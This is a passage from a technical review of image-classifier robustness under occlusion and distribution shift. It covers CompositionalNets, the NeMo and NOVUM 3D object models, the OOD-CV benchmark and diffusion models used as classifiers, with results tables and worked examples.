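Without the occluder model, the car scores −11 and the bus −7.5, so the bus wins even though it fits the visible parts worse. With the occluder model, the car's third score rises from −9 to −3, which raises its total to −5. The bus stays at −7.5 because its template already scores higher than the occluder model everywhere. If the shrub also hid the front wheel, the car would score −7 and still win narrowly.

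The occluder model must explain image patches neither too well nor too poorly. In this example, the car wins if the occluder's score is between −5.5 and −1. Below that range, a hidden wheel still lowers the car's score too much for it to win. Above it, the occluder model explains every position better than either template, so the two classes tie.

A CompositionalNet does all of this in a single pass through the network. It compares four templates per class and determines separately at each position whether the object is visible, whereas ABS searches for a good reconstruction. CompositionalNets have explicit structure and a partly generative objective, but they do almost no search.

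### Accuracy by amount of occlusion

The first set of tests used vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects' poses. The researchers covered part of each vehicle with white boxes, random noise, textured patches or cut-outs of other objects. None of the models was trained on occluded vehicles. The table gives the percentage of vehicles classified correctly, averaged over the four kinds of occluder. It includes three backbones, each with its ordinary classification layers and with the compositional model replacing those layers.

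| Model | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.9 |
| VGG-16, compositional | 99.3 | 98.1 | 95.5 | 83.8 |
| ResNet50 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 66.3 |
| ResNet50, compositional | 99.3 | 98.2 | 94.9 | 80.5 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 97.5 | 89.2 | 59.5 |
| ResNeXt, compositional | 99.7 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 85.5 |

ResNeXt was the most accurate ordinary network on fully visible vehicles and the least accurate on heavily hidden ones, so the usual benchmark score would have been a poor guide to accuracy on hidden vehicles. The compositional versions were no less accurate on visible vehicles and 14 to 26 percentage points more accurate on the most heavily hidden ones. People were more accurate still, correctly classifying 98.3 percent of the most heavily hidden vehicles in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu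 and colleagues, 2019).

A simpler remedy is to train an ordinary network on occluded images. The second set of tests includes this comparison, using vehicles from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which real objects hide one another. Some of the ordinary networks were trained on images with all four kinds of artificial occluder pasted onto the vehicles, which made their training set five times larger.

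| Model | Occluders in training | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| VGG-16, compositional | No | 99.1 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 82.2 |
| ResNet50 | No | 99.6 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 67.1 |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 99.6 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 84.9 |
| ResNet50, compositional | No | 99.2 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
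| ResNeXt | No | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 |
| ResNeXt | Yes | 99.6 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| ResNeXt, compositional | No | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 |

The compositional models clearly beat ordinary networks trained only on fully visible vehicles. Their lead over networks trained with pasted occluders is much less certain. The heaviest occlusion level contains 73 photographs, so scores of 91.8 and 89.0 percent differ by only two photographs (67 correct versus 65). For VGG-16 the difference is one photograph, and at 40–60 percent occlusion the ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet50 did slightly better than the compositional models. A cruder form of training, which blanks out random squares, helped VGG-16 less, bringing it to 75.3 percent at the heaviest level. Pasting occluders into the training images thus achieved nearly as much as building an occluder model, but required more training.

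Both sets of tests involve a small number of vehicle types, which are rigid and fairly easy to tell apart. Kortylewski and colleagues also tried 100 categories from ImageNet. With 60–80 percent of the object hidden, the compositional ResNeXt classified 16.0 percent correctly, compared with 10.5 percent for an ordinary ResNeXt trained on images with squares blanked out. On fully visible objects, the compositional model was about three points less accurate. Fixed templates represent the moving limbs of animals badly, and Kortylewski and colleagues expect better results from models that allow for this movement. Even for rigid objects, four flat templates are a rough substitute for three-dimensional shape, which later models such as NOVUM represent directly.

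### Structure without generative training

The training loss of a CompositionalNet has a discriminative term, which rewards correct labels, and two generative terms. The first generative term rewards dictionary vectors that lie close to the features in the training images, and the second rewards templates that make the observed parts likely. Kortylewski and colleagues switched these terms on and off in the ResNeXt version, which helps separate the effect of structure from the effect of generative training. The accuracies below are again for PASCAL3D+ vehicles, averaged over the four kinds of occluder.

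| Training of the compositional model | 0% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Generative initialization only | 98.1 | 74.5 |
| Then discriminative term only | 99.5 | 61.8 |
| Then discriminative and both generative terms | 99.7 | 85.5 |

When trained with the discriminative term alone, the model still had its templates and occluder model, but it did hardly better on heavily hidden vehicles than an ordinary ResNeXt, which scored 59.5. A likely reason is that this training changes the dictionary and templates in whatever way best separates the classes, so their scores no longer measure how well a patch fits the object and can't be meaningfully compared with the occluder's scores. The generative terms keep the two sets of scores comparable.

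This is good evidence that structure and generative training can depend on each other. But it doesn't support purely generative training, because adding all three terms raised accuracy under heavy occlusion from 74.5 to 85.5 percent.

The generative part also models only the backbone's features, not the pixels. Fetaya and colleagues had found that most of the training signal in a pixel model comes from details irrelevant to the label, and modeling features avoids much of that problem. But the features come from a discriminative classifier trained on ImageNet, and the main experiments left its weights unchanged. If the backbone has learned to discard information that matters, the compositional model can't recover it. A sample from the model would also be a grid of feature vectors, so nobody can apply Grenander's test of drawing random samples and looking at them.

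### Locating occluders and discounting the background

The model also uses these two scores to map what is hidden, marking a position as occluded where O_i exceeds E_i for the winning template. Kortylewski and colleagues compared these maps with the true outlines of the occluders, using only images that the model had classified correctly. The maps were fairly accurate, although the training images had no occluder labels. Boxes were easier to locate than natural objects with irregular outlines. An earlier version of the model, which recorded only whether each part was present or absent, did much worse because it discarded information that helps distinguish an object from an occluder.

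More accurate maps of the occluders did not always go with better classification. The versions built on the last layer of each backbone located natural objects about equally well, yet at the heaviest level of occlusion the ResNeXt version classified vehicles behind such objects more than ten points better than the other two. A VGG-16 version built on an earlier layer located occluders more accurately and classified 88.1 percent of these vehicles correctly, compared with 83.3 percent for ResNeXt, but its average classification accuracy was lower than ResNeXt's. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that ResNeXt's features change less when something covers part of an object. That helps classification but makes hidden and visible patches harder to tell apart. So some of the robustness of the best CompositionalNet probably comes from its backbone and not from reasoning about occluders.

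The background causes a separate problem when the task is to find objects in a larger scene. Airplanes in the training photographs usually have blue sky around them, and a template that includes the surroundings learns to expect it. When most of an airplane is hidden, the sky can dominate the score and produce false detections where there is no airplane. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) therefore splits each template into an object part and a context part:

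p(f_i) = ω p_context(f_i) + (1 − ω) p_object(f_i)

To train the two parts, the researchers define context as everything outside the boxes that annotators drew around objects, plus any patch inside a box that closely resembles those surroundings. The designer then chooses the weight ω. The next table gives average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, on MS-COCO vehicles. Faster R-CNN is a widely used detector, and the CompositionalNets use VGG-16.

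| Detector | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted occluders | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0.2 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0 | 89.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 |

At the heaviest occlusion level, lowering the context weight ω from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the score by 19 points. With equal weights, the CompositionalNet scored lower at that level than a Faster R-CNN trained with pasted occluders, so an occluder model did not by itself stop the detector from relying on the background. Removing the context entirely gave the best score on visible vehicles but a lower one on hidden vehicles, presumably because a road is useful evidence when only a bumper is visible. The model's structure separates the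 spurious feature from the object, but a person still has to choose how much weight to give it.

These detectors also need to place the template correctly. When Kortylewski and colleagues took candidate boxes from a standard proposal network, whose boxes tend to enclose only the visible part of an object, the score on fully visible vehicles fell to 60.0. They solved this by using the detected parts to vote for the object's centre and two corners of its box.

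### Large pretrained models under occlusion

The networks in these comparisons are old, and much larger models have since been trained on far more images. In tests from 2025 and 2026, these newer models handled occlusion better but still had clear weaknesses. None of the tests ran a CompositionalNet on the same images, so they don't show whether an explicit part model would still help.

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with written labels. The test photographs showed 18 kinds of military vehicle, with grey shapes covering between 0 and 100 percent of each image. The pattern of the occlusion mattered as much as its amount. One strong model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when vertical bars hid 80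 percent of the image, and 60 points when thin streaks of simulated rain hid the same share. Streaks and dots leave few parts intact, so they would presumably reduce a part-based model's accuracy too.

Their robustness score is the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion divided by the accuracy on clear images. Among models trained by one method, the score rose from 56 to 77 percent as the number of parameters grew from 90 million to 1.9 billion, although the larger models also received sharper images. Two smaller models were equally accurate on clear images, but under simulated snow the transformer scored 60 percent and the convolutional network scored 38 percent. So scale and architecture can improve robustness considerably without an explicit model of occluders.

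Van Woerden and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can reduce robustness. When they trained a new final layer on the military vehicles, accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, while the robustness score under snow fell from 54 to 36 percent. But multiplying each score by the matching clear-image accuracy gives an average accuracy under snow of about 30 percent before fine-tuning and 32 percent after. The fine-tuned model lost more accuracy under occlusion because it started from a higher level, and its answers were no worse overall.

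The training method seems to matter as well. *PoseBench* (2026) compares how well the features of pretrained models capture an object's pose. When less than a quarter of the object's surface was visible, performance had dropped least for DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, and most for transformers trained on labels and BEiT, which learns by predicting masked patches of images. Training a model to predict masked patches therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be robust to real occluders.

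Models that answer questions about images also have difficulty with hidden objects. *CAPTURe* (2025) tested them on counting objects arranged in a regular pattern when something covered part of it. On real photographs, the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 13.3 to 14.8 percent when part of the pattern was hidden, compared with 3.8 percent for people. Occlusion explains little of that gap, because GPT-4o already counted badly when everything was visible. GPT-4o is also several generations old now.

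Two recent methods add a step to handle the occluder and leave recognition to the large model. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) combines video frames to reconstruct an object behind scattered obstacles such as foliage. A standard CLIP model failed on the original images above 30 percent occlusion, but classified the reconstructed images perfectly up to 90 percent. The comparison favours reconstruction because the combined frames show more of the object than any single frame does.

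Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, trained a classifier based on DINOv2 to distinguish 196 types of car in single images, then covered parts of the cars with plain grey or with cut-outs of smoke, foliage and rubble. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy much more than grey shapes of the same size, and the network's attention maps often shifted from the car to the occluder. Both kinds of cover hide the same amount of the car, so the extra loss of accuracy must come from misleading patterns in the foliage and rubble.

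Gijzen and colleagues' remedy closely resembles an occluder model. It compares every patch of a new image with patches from clean photographs of cars, marks whatever looks unfamiliar as an occluder, and paints it grey. It then estimates how much is hidden and chooses a classifier fine-tuned for that amount. The area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion was 23.7 points higher than with fine-tuning on clear images, and 18.5 points higher than with ordinary training on occluded ones. The method thus improved a discriminative classifier by assuming that something may stand in front of the object, without a generative model of the cars.

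## Three-dimensional object models under natural shifts

A CompositionalNet uses flat templates that each cover only a limited range of viewing directions. A three-dimensional model can cover every direction, including those missing from the training photographs. Some of the researchers who developed CompositionalNets therefore built such models and tested them on photographs with unusual viewpoints, shapes, surroundings and weather.

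### Rendering features instead of pixels

*NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) estimates an object's pose, meaning its orientation relative to the camera. The traditional approach, pixel-based analysis by synthesis, searches for the pose whose rendered image best matches the photograph. This works poorly if the rendered car is red and the photographed one is blue, because the pixels differ even when the pose is right. The search also tends to get stuck on poses that are better than similar poses but not the best overall.

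NeMo renders features instead of pixels. It represents a category as a mesh, a surface defined by connected points, with a feature vector at each point. For any pose, it can calculate where the visible points would appear in the image and compare their vectors with those a convolutional network extracts there. NeMo tries 144 poses, keeps the best one and refines it by gradient descent. As in a CompositionalNet, a background model can account for patches that don't fit the object. The whole process takes about eight seconds per image.

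The search only works if different parts of the object have different features. NeMo therefore uses contrastive training to make the features of a car's front and back tyres, for example, differ from each other and from those of the background. NeMo estimated 86.7 percent of poses to within 30 degrees with these features, but 69.7 percent when it used features from an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

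The shape of the mesh mattered much less. Replacing the detailed meshes with a plain box for each category raised that share from 84.1 to 86.1 percent, perhaps because simplifying the detailed meshes had removed some parts. The best version of NeMo used several boxes per category. It did about as well as a ResNet50 trained to predict the pose directly on fully visible objects (86.7 against 87.6 percent), and slightly better when 60–80 percent of the object was hidden (47.1 against 43.1 percent). When an estimate had to be within 10 degrees, NeMo did much better even on fully visible objects (63.2 against 43.9 percent).

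### How NOVUM classifies an image

NeMo estimates the pose of an object whose category is already known. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to classification. It represents each category by about 1,100 Gaussians, which are soft-edged blobs, spread over the surface of a box. Each Gaussian k has a feature vector C_k of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. All the categories share one convolutional network, a ResNet50 with extra layers that produce a finer grid of features.

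Every training photograph comes with a category label and a pose label. The pose label makes it possible to project the box into the photograph and find the image feature f at the place where each visible Gaussian lands. The training loss for that Gaussian is

loss = −log [ exp(f · C_k) / (S_same + w_b S_background + w_o S_other) ]

Each S is a sum of exp(f · C) over a set of stored vectors. S_same covers the Gaussians of the same object, S_background covers features sampled from the surroundings of objects, and S_other covers the Gaussians of all other categories. The weights w_b and w_o scale S_background and S_other. To reduce the loss, the network has to make the feature of a bus's front wheel resemble the stored vector for that wheel and differ from the vectors for the bus's rear window, the road and every part of a car. S_same leaves out the Gaussian's close neighbours, because adjacent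 patches of a door should have similar features. After each training step, C_k moves a tenth of the way towards the feature just observed.

To classify a new image, NOVUM compares the feature f_i at each position i with all the stored vectors:

score(y) = sum over i of max( best match to f_i in category y, best match to f_i in the background )

Suppose a photograph has three patches, showing a wheel, a windscreen and a snowdrift. With invented numbers, the best matches might be:

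| Patch | Bus | Car | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Windscreen | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Snowdrift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The bus scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4 and the car scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.9. The snowdrift adds 0.9 to both, so it can't favour either category. This protection weakens when the surroundings resemble nothing in the background set, because a chance resemblance to part of a car then raises the car's score.

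The score also doesn't depend on where the patches are. A wheel feature counts just as much above the windscreen as below it, so NOVUM uses no geometry to choose the category. This step takes only a few hundredths of a second. To estimate the pose, NOVUM then renders the Gaussians of the chosen category and adjusts their orientation by gradient descent, as NeMo does. Classification therefore uses structure learned in training but no analysis by synthesis. The training objective is also largely discriminative, since it rewards telling parts and categories apart.

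### Photographs that differ in one respect

The main test of NOVUM was *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of photographs of ten categories of rigid objects, such as buses, chairs and airplanes. It covers five "nuisances", properties that can change without changing the category: pose, shape, texture, context and weather. The training images come from PASCAL3D+. To find unusual test images, Zhao and colleagues searched the internet for combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", and tried to keep only pictures that were unusual in a single respect. They also removed some poses and shapes from the training set and used them for testing.

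They first tested a ResNet50 on pictures cropped to the object. It classified 85.2 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 69.2 percent of those with unusual weather and 73.8 percent of those with unusual poses. Unusual context reduced accuracy the least, to 78.7 percent. Combined shifts reduced it further, for example to 60.7 percent when both pose and context were unusual.

The ranking of the nuisances depends on the choice of pictures. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a larger test set, and context was the most harmful of the five nuisances, with 65.1 percent correct. The pictures may also differ from the training set in unintended ways. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared a ResNet50's accuracy on OOD-CV's weather photographs with its accuracy on generated images of increasingly severe weather. The network always did better on the generated images, which suggests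 that the real photographs contain other strong nuisances, although the generated images may just be easier.

### NOVUM's accuracy and the choice of baseline

Jesslen and colleagues compared NOVUM with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. The figures for hidden objects are averages over three levels of occlusion between 20 and 80 percent. Each corrupted image had one of 12 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog or warping.

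| Model | Ordinary images | Partly hidden objects | Corrupted images | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 51.4 |
| Swin-T | 99.4 | 72.4 | 78.9 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3 | 74.8 | 87.6 | 59.0 |
| NOVUM | 99.5 | 81.6 | 91.3 | 85.2 |

All five models were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but NOVUM led by 21 points on OOD-CV. It led on all five nuisances, with accuracy ranging from 82.8 percent on unusual weather to 90.1 percent on unusual textures. Its advantage on corrupted images was less consistent. It classified 97.2 percent of warped images correctly, compared with 84.8 percent for ViT-B/16, but only 65.7 percent of images blurred as if by frosted glass, compared with 78.1 percent for ViT-B/16.

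NOVUM's lead on OOD-CV depends heavily on how the baselines were set up. Jesslen and colleagues report 51.4 percent for ResNet50, but Zhao and colleagues' results for the same architecture average 74.2 percent over the five nuisances in the 2021 test set and 69.8 percent in the larger one. Cropping is one possible reason for the difference, since it also helped with Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. Zhao and colleagues cropped their pictures to the object, whereas NOVUM takes a larger frame of 640 by 800 pixels. Against the higher ResNet50 figures, NOVUM's lead falls from 34 points to between 11 and 15. With AugMix, a method that distorts and blends training images, the 2021 average rises to 77.2 percent and the lead falls to 8 points. These comparisons are rough because nobody has reported NOVUM's accuracy on the cropped pictures.

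NOVUM's effective robustness is also unknown, because Jesslen and colleagues do not report its accuracy on OOD-CV's in-distribution images, on which Zhao and colleagues' ResNet50 scored 85.2 percent. The 99 percent scores are for a different set of ordinary images.

### What produces the gain

Search at test time contributes almost nothing to these results. RCNet, an earlier model from the same group that is presented in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' 2023 article, classified images through analysis by synthesis. For each category, it fitted a box of features to the image by adjusting the pose, then chose the category with the best fit. RCNet classified 86.0 percent of OOD-CV images correctly, compared with 85.2 percent for NOVUM, and their accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects differed by no more than 0.1 points. RCNet's search took about 0.8 seconds per image on eight graphics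 processors. The two models' training losses differ in detail, but the results suggest that nearly all of the robustness comes from the features.

Three-dimensional shape also matters little for classification. When Jesslen and colleagues replaced the box with a sphere for every category, accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects fell only from 59.2 to 59.0 percent. They then replaced the 1,100 Gaussians of each category with a single feature vector, and accuracy fell to 44.0 percent, which they take as a sign that geometry is important during training.

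However, the single-vector version also lacked background features. Removing only those features lowered accuracy from 59.2 to 53.0 percent, so about 6 of the 15 points come from the background model and 9 from reducing each category to one vector. Those 9 points show that having many distinct parts helps, not that the parts must be arranged in three dimensions. A fairer test would keep 1,100 vectors per category but assign them to image patches without using pose. To save computation, Jesslen and colleagues ran these tests only on ordinary and partly hidden objects, so the cause of the much larger lead on OOD-CV is even less certain.

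Training the categories against one another was essential. Jesslen and colleagues also turned NeMo into a classifier by training a separate model for each category and choosing the one that best reconstructed the image's features, much as ABS does with digits. This classifier had three-dimensional structure, a generative model of features and a search at test time. It scored 88.0 percent on ordinary images and 46.3 percent on OOD-CV, worse than all four baselines. Each model had its own feature extractor, and nothing in training made their scores comparable. CompositionalNets also needed a discriminative term to reach their best accuracy.

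NOVUM's pose estimates are further evidence against a purely geometric explanation. On OOD-CV, it estimated 52.9 percent of poses to within 30 degrees, compared with 51.8 percent for ResNet50. This small lead depends on the method of averaging, since the plain average of NOVUM's results for the five nuisances is 50.2 percent. Within 10 degrees, NOVUM led by 22.8 to 18.0 percent. It classified 88.1 percent of objects in unusual poses correctly but estimated only 24.8 percent of their poses to within 30 degrees, compared with 50.5 percent for ResNet50. If NOVUM recognized these objects by estimating their pose, it should have misclassified many more of them.

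The published pose results are inconsistent, though. In the same table, NeMo gets 35.3 percent of the unusual poses right, but Zhao and colleagues report 56.9 percent for NeMo and 45.2 percent for a ResNet50. They also found that NeMo helped with unusual shapes (51.7 against 43.5 percent) but made almost no difference for texture, context or weather. AugMix showed the opposite pattern in their 2021 classification tests, raising ResNet50's accuracy by four to six points on texture, context and weather, but not on shape or pose. So explicit geometry may help estimate the pose of oddly shaped or oddly placed objects, but it can't easily explain why NOVUM classifies familiar shapes in unfamiliar weather so well.

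### The cost of pose labels

Training NOVUM requires the pose of every object. To label a pose, an annotator picks a computer model that resembles the object and marks matching points on the model and the photograph. Annotating OOD-CV with poses and other labels took more than 650 hours in total, or about 15 minutes per image, whereas a category label takes seconds.

The baselines also used the pose labels, to train a second output that predicts pose, so extra information alone does not explain NOVUM's lead. But a network can learn to predict pose through a separate output without changing how it recognizes categories. NOVUM uses the pose label to determine which part of the object each image feature should represent, which affects every feature used for classification.

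The fixed boxes also limit what NOVUM can represent. It has been tested on only 10 to 12 categories of mostly rigid objects, and Jesslen and colleagues expect deformable shapes to help with categories whose members vary widely. *iNeMo* (Fischer, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 100 categories, still using pose labels. Its model learns categories in successive batches. To add new categories without forgetting old ones, it reserves a separate region of the feature space for each category in advance. Averaged over the stages of training, it classified 84 to 89 percent of test images correctly, compared with at most 79 percent for six other methods of learning in batches.

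On OOD-CV, iNeMo averaged 80.8 percent, compared with 56 to 64 percent for the other methods. All of them started from the same ResNet50, pretrained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO. Part-based training therefore kept its advantage even with good starting features, at least for a network of this size. Part of the gap may be due to severe forgetting in the other methods. iNeMo's average can't be compared directly with NOVUM's 85.2 percent, because it includes early stages with only a few categories.

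*Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) replaces NOVUM's thousands of stored vectors with a smaller set of concepts that people can inspect, but it too learns from pose labels.

### Large pretrained encoders

Jesslen and colleagues used baseline networks that date from 2015 to 2022 and have fewer than 100 million parameters. Neither they nor Fischer and colleagues tested a large modern encoder such as DINOv2 on OOD-CV, so it is unclear how much of NOVUM's lead would remain against one. Distribution shift still affects large encoders, since Sudakov and colleagues found that even DINOv2 was much less accurate on sketches than on photographs, but sketches differ from photographs much more than a bus in snow differs from a bus in sunshine.

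A high OOD-CV score from such an encoder would also be hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found their unusual pictures through public search engines, so a model trained on web images may have seen many similar pictures, or even the same ones. For that model, a car shaped like a hot dog might not be out-of-distribution. A fair test would need new photographs, or a structured model built on the same encoder.

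In *DINeMo*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a model of the second kind, though only for cars, using large pretrained models to replace the pose labels. Their method renders a template car from several directions and matches each patch of a photograph to the template, using features from DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. These matches often confuse left and right because the two sides of a car look much the same. To correct this, the method estimates the car's orientation from all the matches together, then gives less weight to matches with parts that would be hidden from that direction. It then trains a model like NeMo on the corrected matches.

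Trained without pose labels, DINeMo estimated the poses of 92.8 percent of fully visible cars to within 30 degrees, compared with 97.9 percent for NOVUM and 95.5 percent for a ResNet50 trained on pose labels. It estimated 78.6 percent to within 10 degrees, above the ResNet50's 63.5 percent but below NOVUM's 94.9 percent. When 60–80 percent of the car was hidden, DINeMo estimated 43.9 percent of poses to within 30 degrees, compared with 49.8 percent for NOVUM and 36.9 percent for the ResNet50. Increasing the number of unlabelled photographs from about 2,000 to 15,000 raised DINeMo's accuracy on visible cars only slightly, from 93.1 to 93.7 percent.

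DINeMo also provides some evidence that explicit structure can improve large pretrained features. One test required matching the same point, such as a particular headlight, in photographs of two different cars. Features from a small DINOv2 model matched 48.4 percent of the points correctly, while DINeMo, which builds on that model, matched 59.1 percent. Combining DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion features without a three-dimensional model gave 53.8 percent, so the extra features account for about half of the improvement. Guo and colleagues did not test DINeMo on classification or on OOD-CV.

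## Diffusion models used as image classifiers

CompositionalNets and NOVUM explicitly model parts, occluders or three-dimensional shape. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, has no such built-in structure, but it can classify images without further training. It therefore offers a fairly clean test of what a generative objective can do without explicit objects or shapes.

### Classifying an image by removing noise

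Many diffusion models take a label or written description as an extra input, so users can choose what to generate. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this input to build a classifier. Their method adds random noise to an image and runs the network once with each candidate label to predict the added noise. The prediction should be more accurate with the right label. The method repeats this with many noise samples and picks the label with the lowest average error.

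Let x be the image, ε the random noise and t the noise level. The noisy image is x_t = a_t x + b_t ε, where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as t increases. If ε̂(x_t, t, y) is the network's prediction of the noise for label y, then

error(y) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, y)‖²

log p(x|y) ≈ constant − error(y)

The second line comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as in ABS. The constant is the same for every label, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. If all labels are equally common, p(y|x) is exp(−error(y)) divided by the sum of exp(−error) over all labels.

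Suppose a photograph shows a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and the only other candidate is the Samoyed, another white breed. With invented numbers, the errors for three noise samples might be:

| Noise sample | Great Pyrenees | Samoyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 415 |
| 2 | 530 | 531 |
| 3 | 468 | 470 |
| Average | 470 | 472 |

The program chooses the Great Pyrenees, to which it assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. The errors differ far more between noise samples than between labels. If the program had tested the Great Pyrenees only on sample 2 and the Samoyed only on sample 1, it would have chosen the wrong breed. Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise samples for every label, so most of the error cancels out.

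The exact bound gives more weight to low noise levels, where the network mostly has to recover fine detail. Li and colleagues got better results by weighting all levels equally, which raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 71.6 to 77.5 percent. This fits Fetaya and colleagues' explanation that most of a photograph's likelihood depends on details that have little to do with its label.

The method is very slow. With 1,000 labels and 100 noise samples for each, classifying one image takes 100,000 passes through the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Li and colleagues saved time by dropping unpromising labels early. For photographs of 37 pet breeds, they tried every label 25 times and then tried only the best five another 225 times each, which takes 2,050 passes instead of 9,250. A pet photograph still took 18 seconds, and an ImageNet photograph took about 1,000 seconds with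 Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Because the method is so slow, researchers have often tested diffusion classifiers on only a few hundred or a few thousand images.

### Results on ImageNet and three shifted test sets

Li and colleagues compared a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet with discriminative networks trained on the same images, to make the comparison of training objectives fair. They also tested the models on three shifted datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet's, ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings.

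| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1 | 66.7 | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 39.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 67.5 | 36.8 | 16.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 63.2 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier had an effective robustness of 15 to 25 points. Earlier researchers had evaluated hundreds of discriminative models, and none of those trained only on ImageNet had meaningful effective robustness. But the diffusion classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was about what its ImageNet accuracy would predict, and on ObjectNet it did worse than a ResNet-50 that was less accurate on ImageNet.

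There are also reasons to discount the ImageNet-A result. Li and colleagues point out that the dataset's photographs were selected using a discriminative network, and different photographs may be difficult for a generative classifier. The result also depended on image resolution. With images 256 pixels wide instead of 512, the diffusion classifier scored 20.0 percent, slightly less than ViT-B/16.

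In another experiment, they compared two ways of classifying images with Stable Diffusion. One was the noise-removal method, and the other was a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images to classify them from Stable Diffusion's internal features. The noise-removal method was somewhat better on ImageNet (61.4 against 56.6 percent) and much better on ObjectNet (43.4 against 10.2 percent). The ResNet-50, a discriminative model, apparently learned to rely on cues that ObjectNet's photographs lack, even though its input came from a generative model. The comparison isn't perfect, because the ResNet-50 received features from one layer at one noise level, while the noise-removal method used the whole network at many noise levels.

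### Shape bias and agreement with human errors

Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. The cue-conflict test measures this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. A model's shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a model names the shape in 600 of the test's 1,200 images, the texture in 200, and something else in 400. Its shape bias is 600/800, or 75 percent, even though it names the shape in only half the images. People have an average shape bias of 96 percent.

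*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) applies this test to three text-to-image generators. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti predicts an image's tokens one at a time. The cue-conflict images are one of the study's 17 datasets. The others include sketches, silhouettes, and blurred, noisy and rotated photographs. In earlier laboratory experiments, 90 people had classified images from these datasets.

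Jaini and colleagues also measured error consistency, which shows whether a model and a person tend to fail on the same images. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each is right on 80 percent of images and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so they will match on 68 percent. If they instead match on 78 percent, their error consistency is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31.

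| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy over 17 datasets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen had the highest shape bias and error consistency of any model tested, but ViT-22B, a discriminative transformer with 22 billion parameters, was more accurate. Another version of ViT-22B reached 84 percent accuracy with an error consistency of only 0.20, so a model can handle distorted images well while making quite different errors from people. All three generators were much worse than people at recognizing rotated objects. They also had difficulty generating rotated objects on request, which suggests they had not learned much about how objects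 look from unusual angles.

### Possible causes of the shape bias

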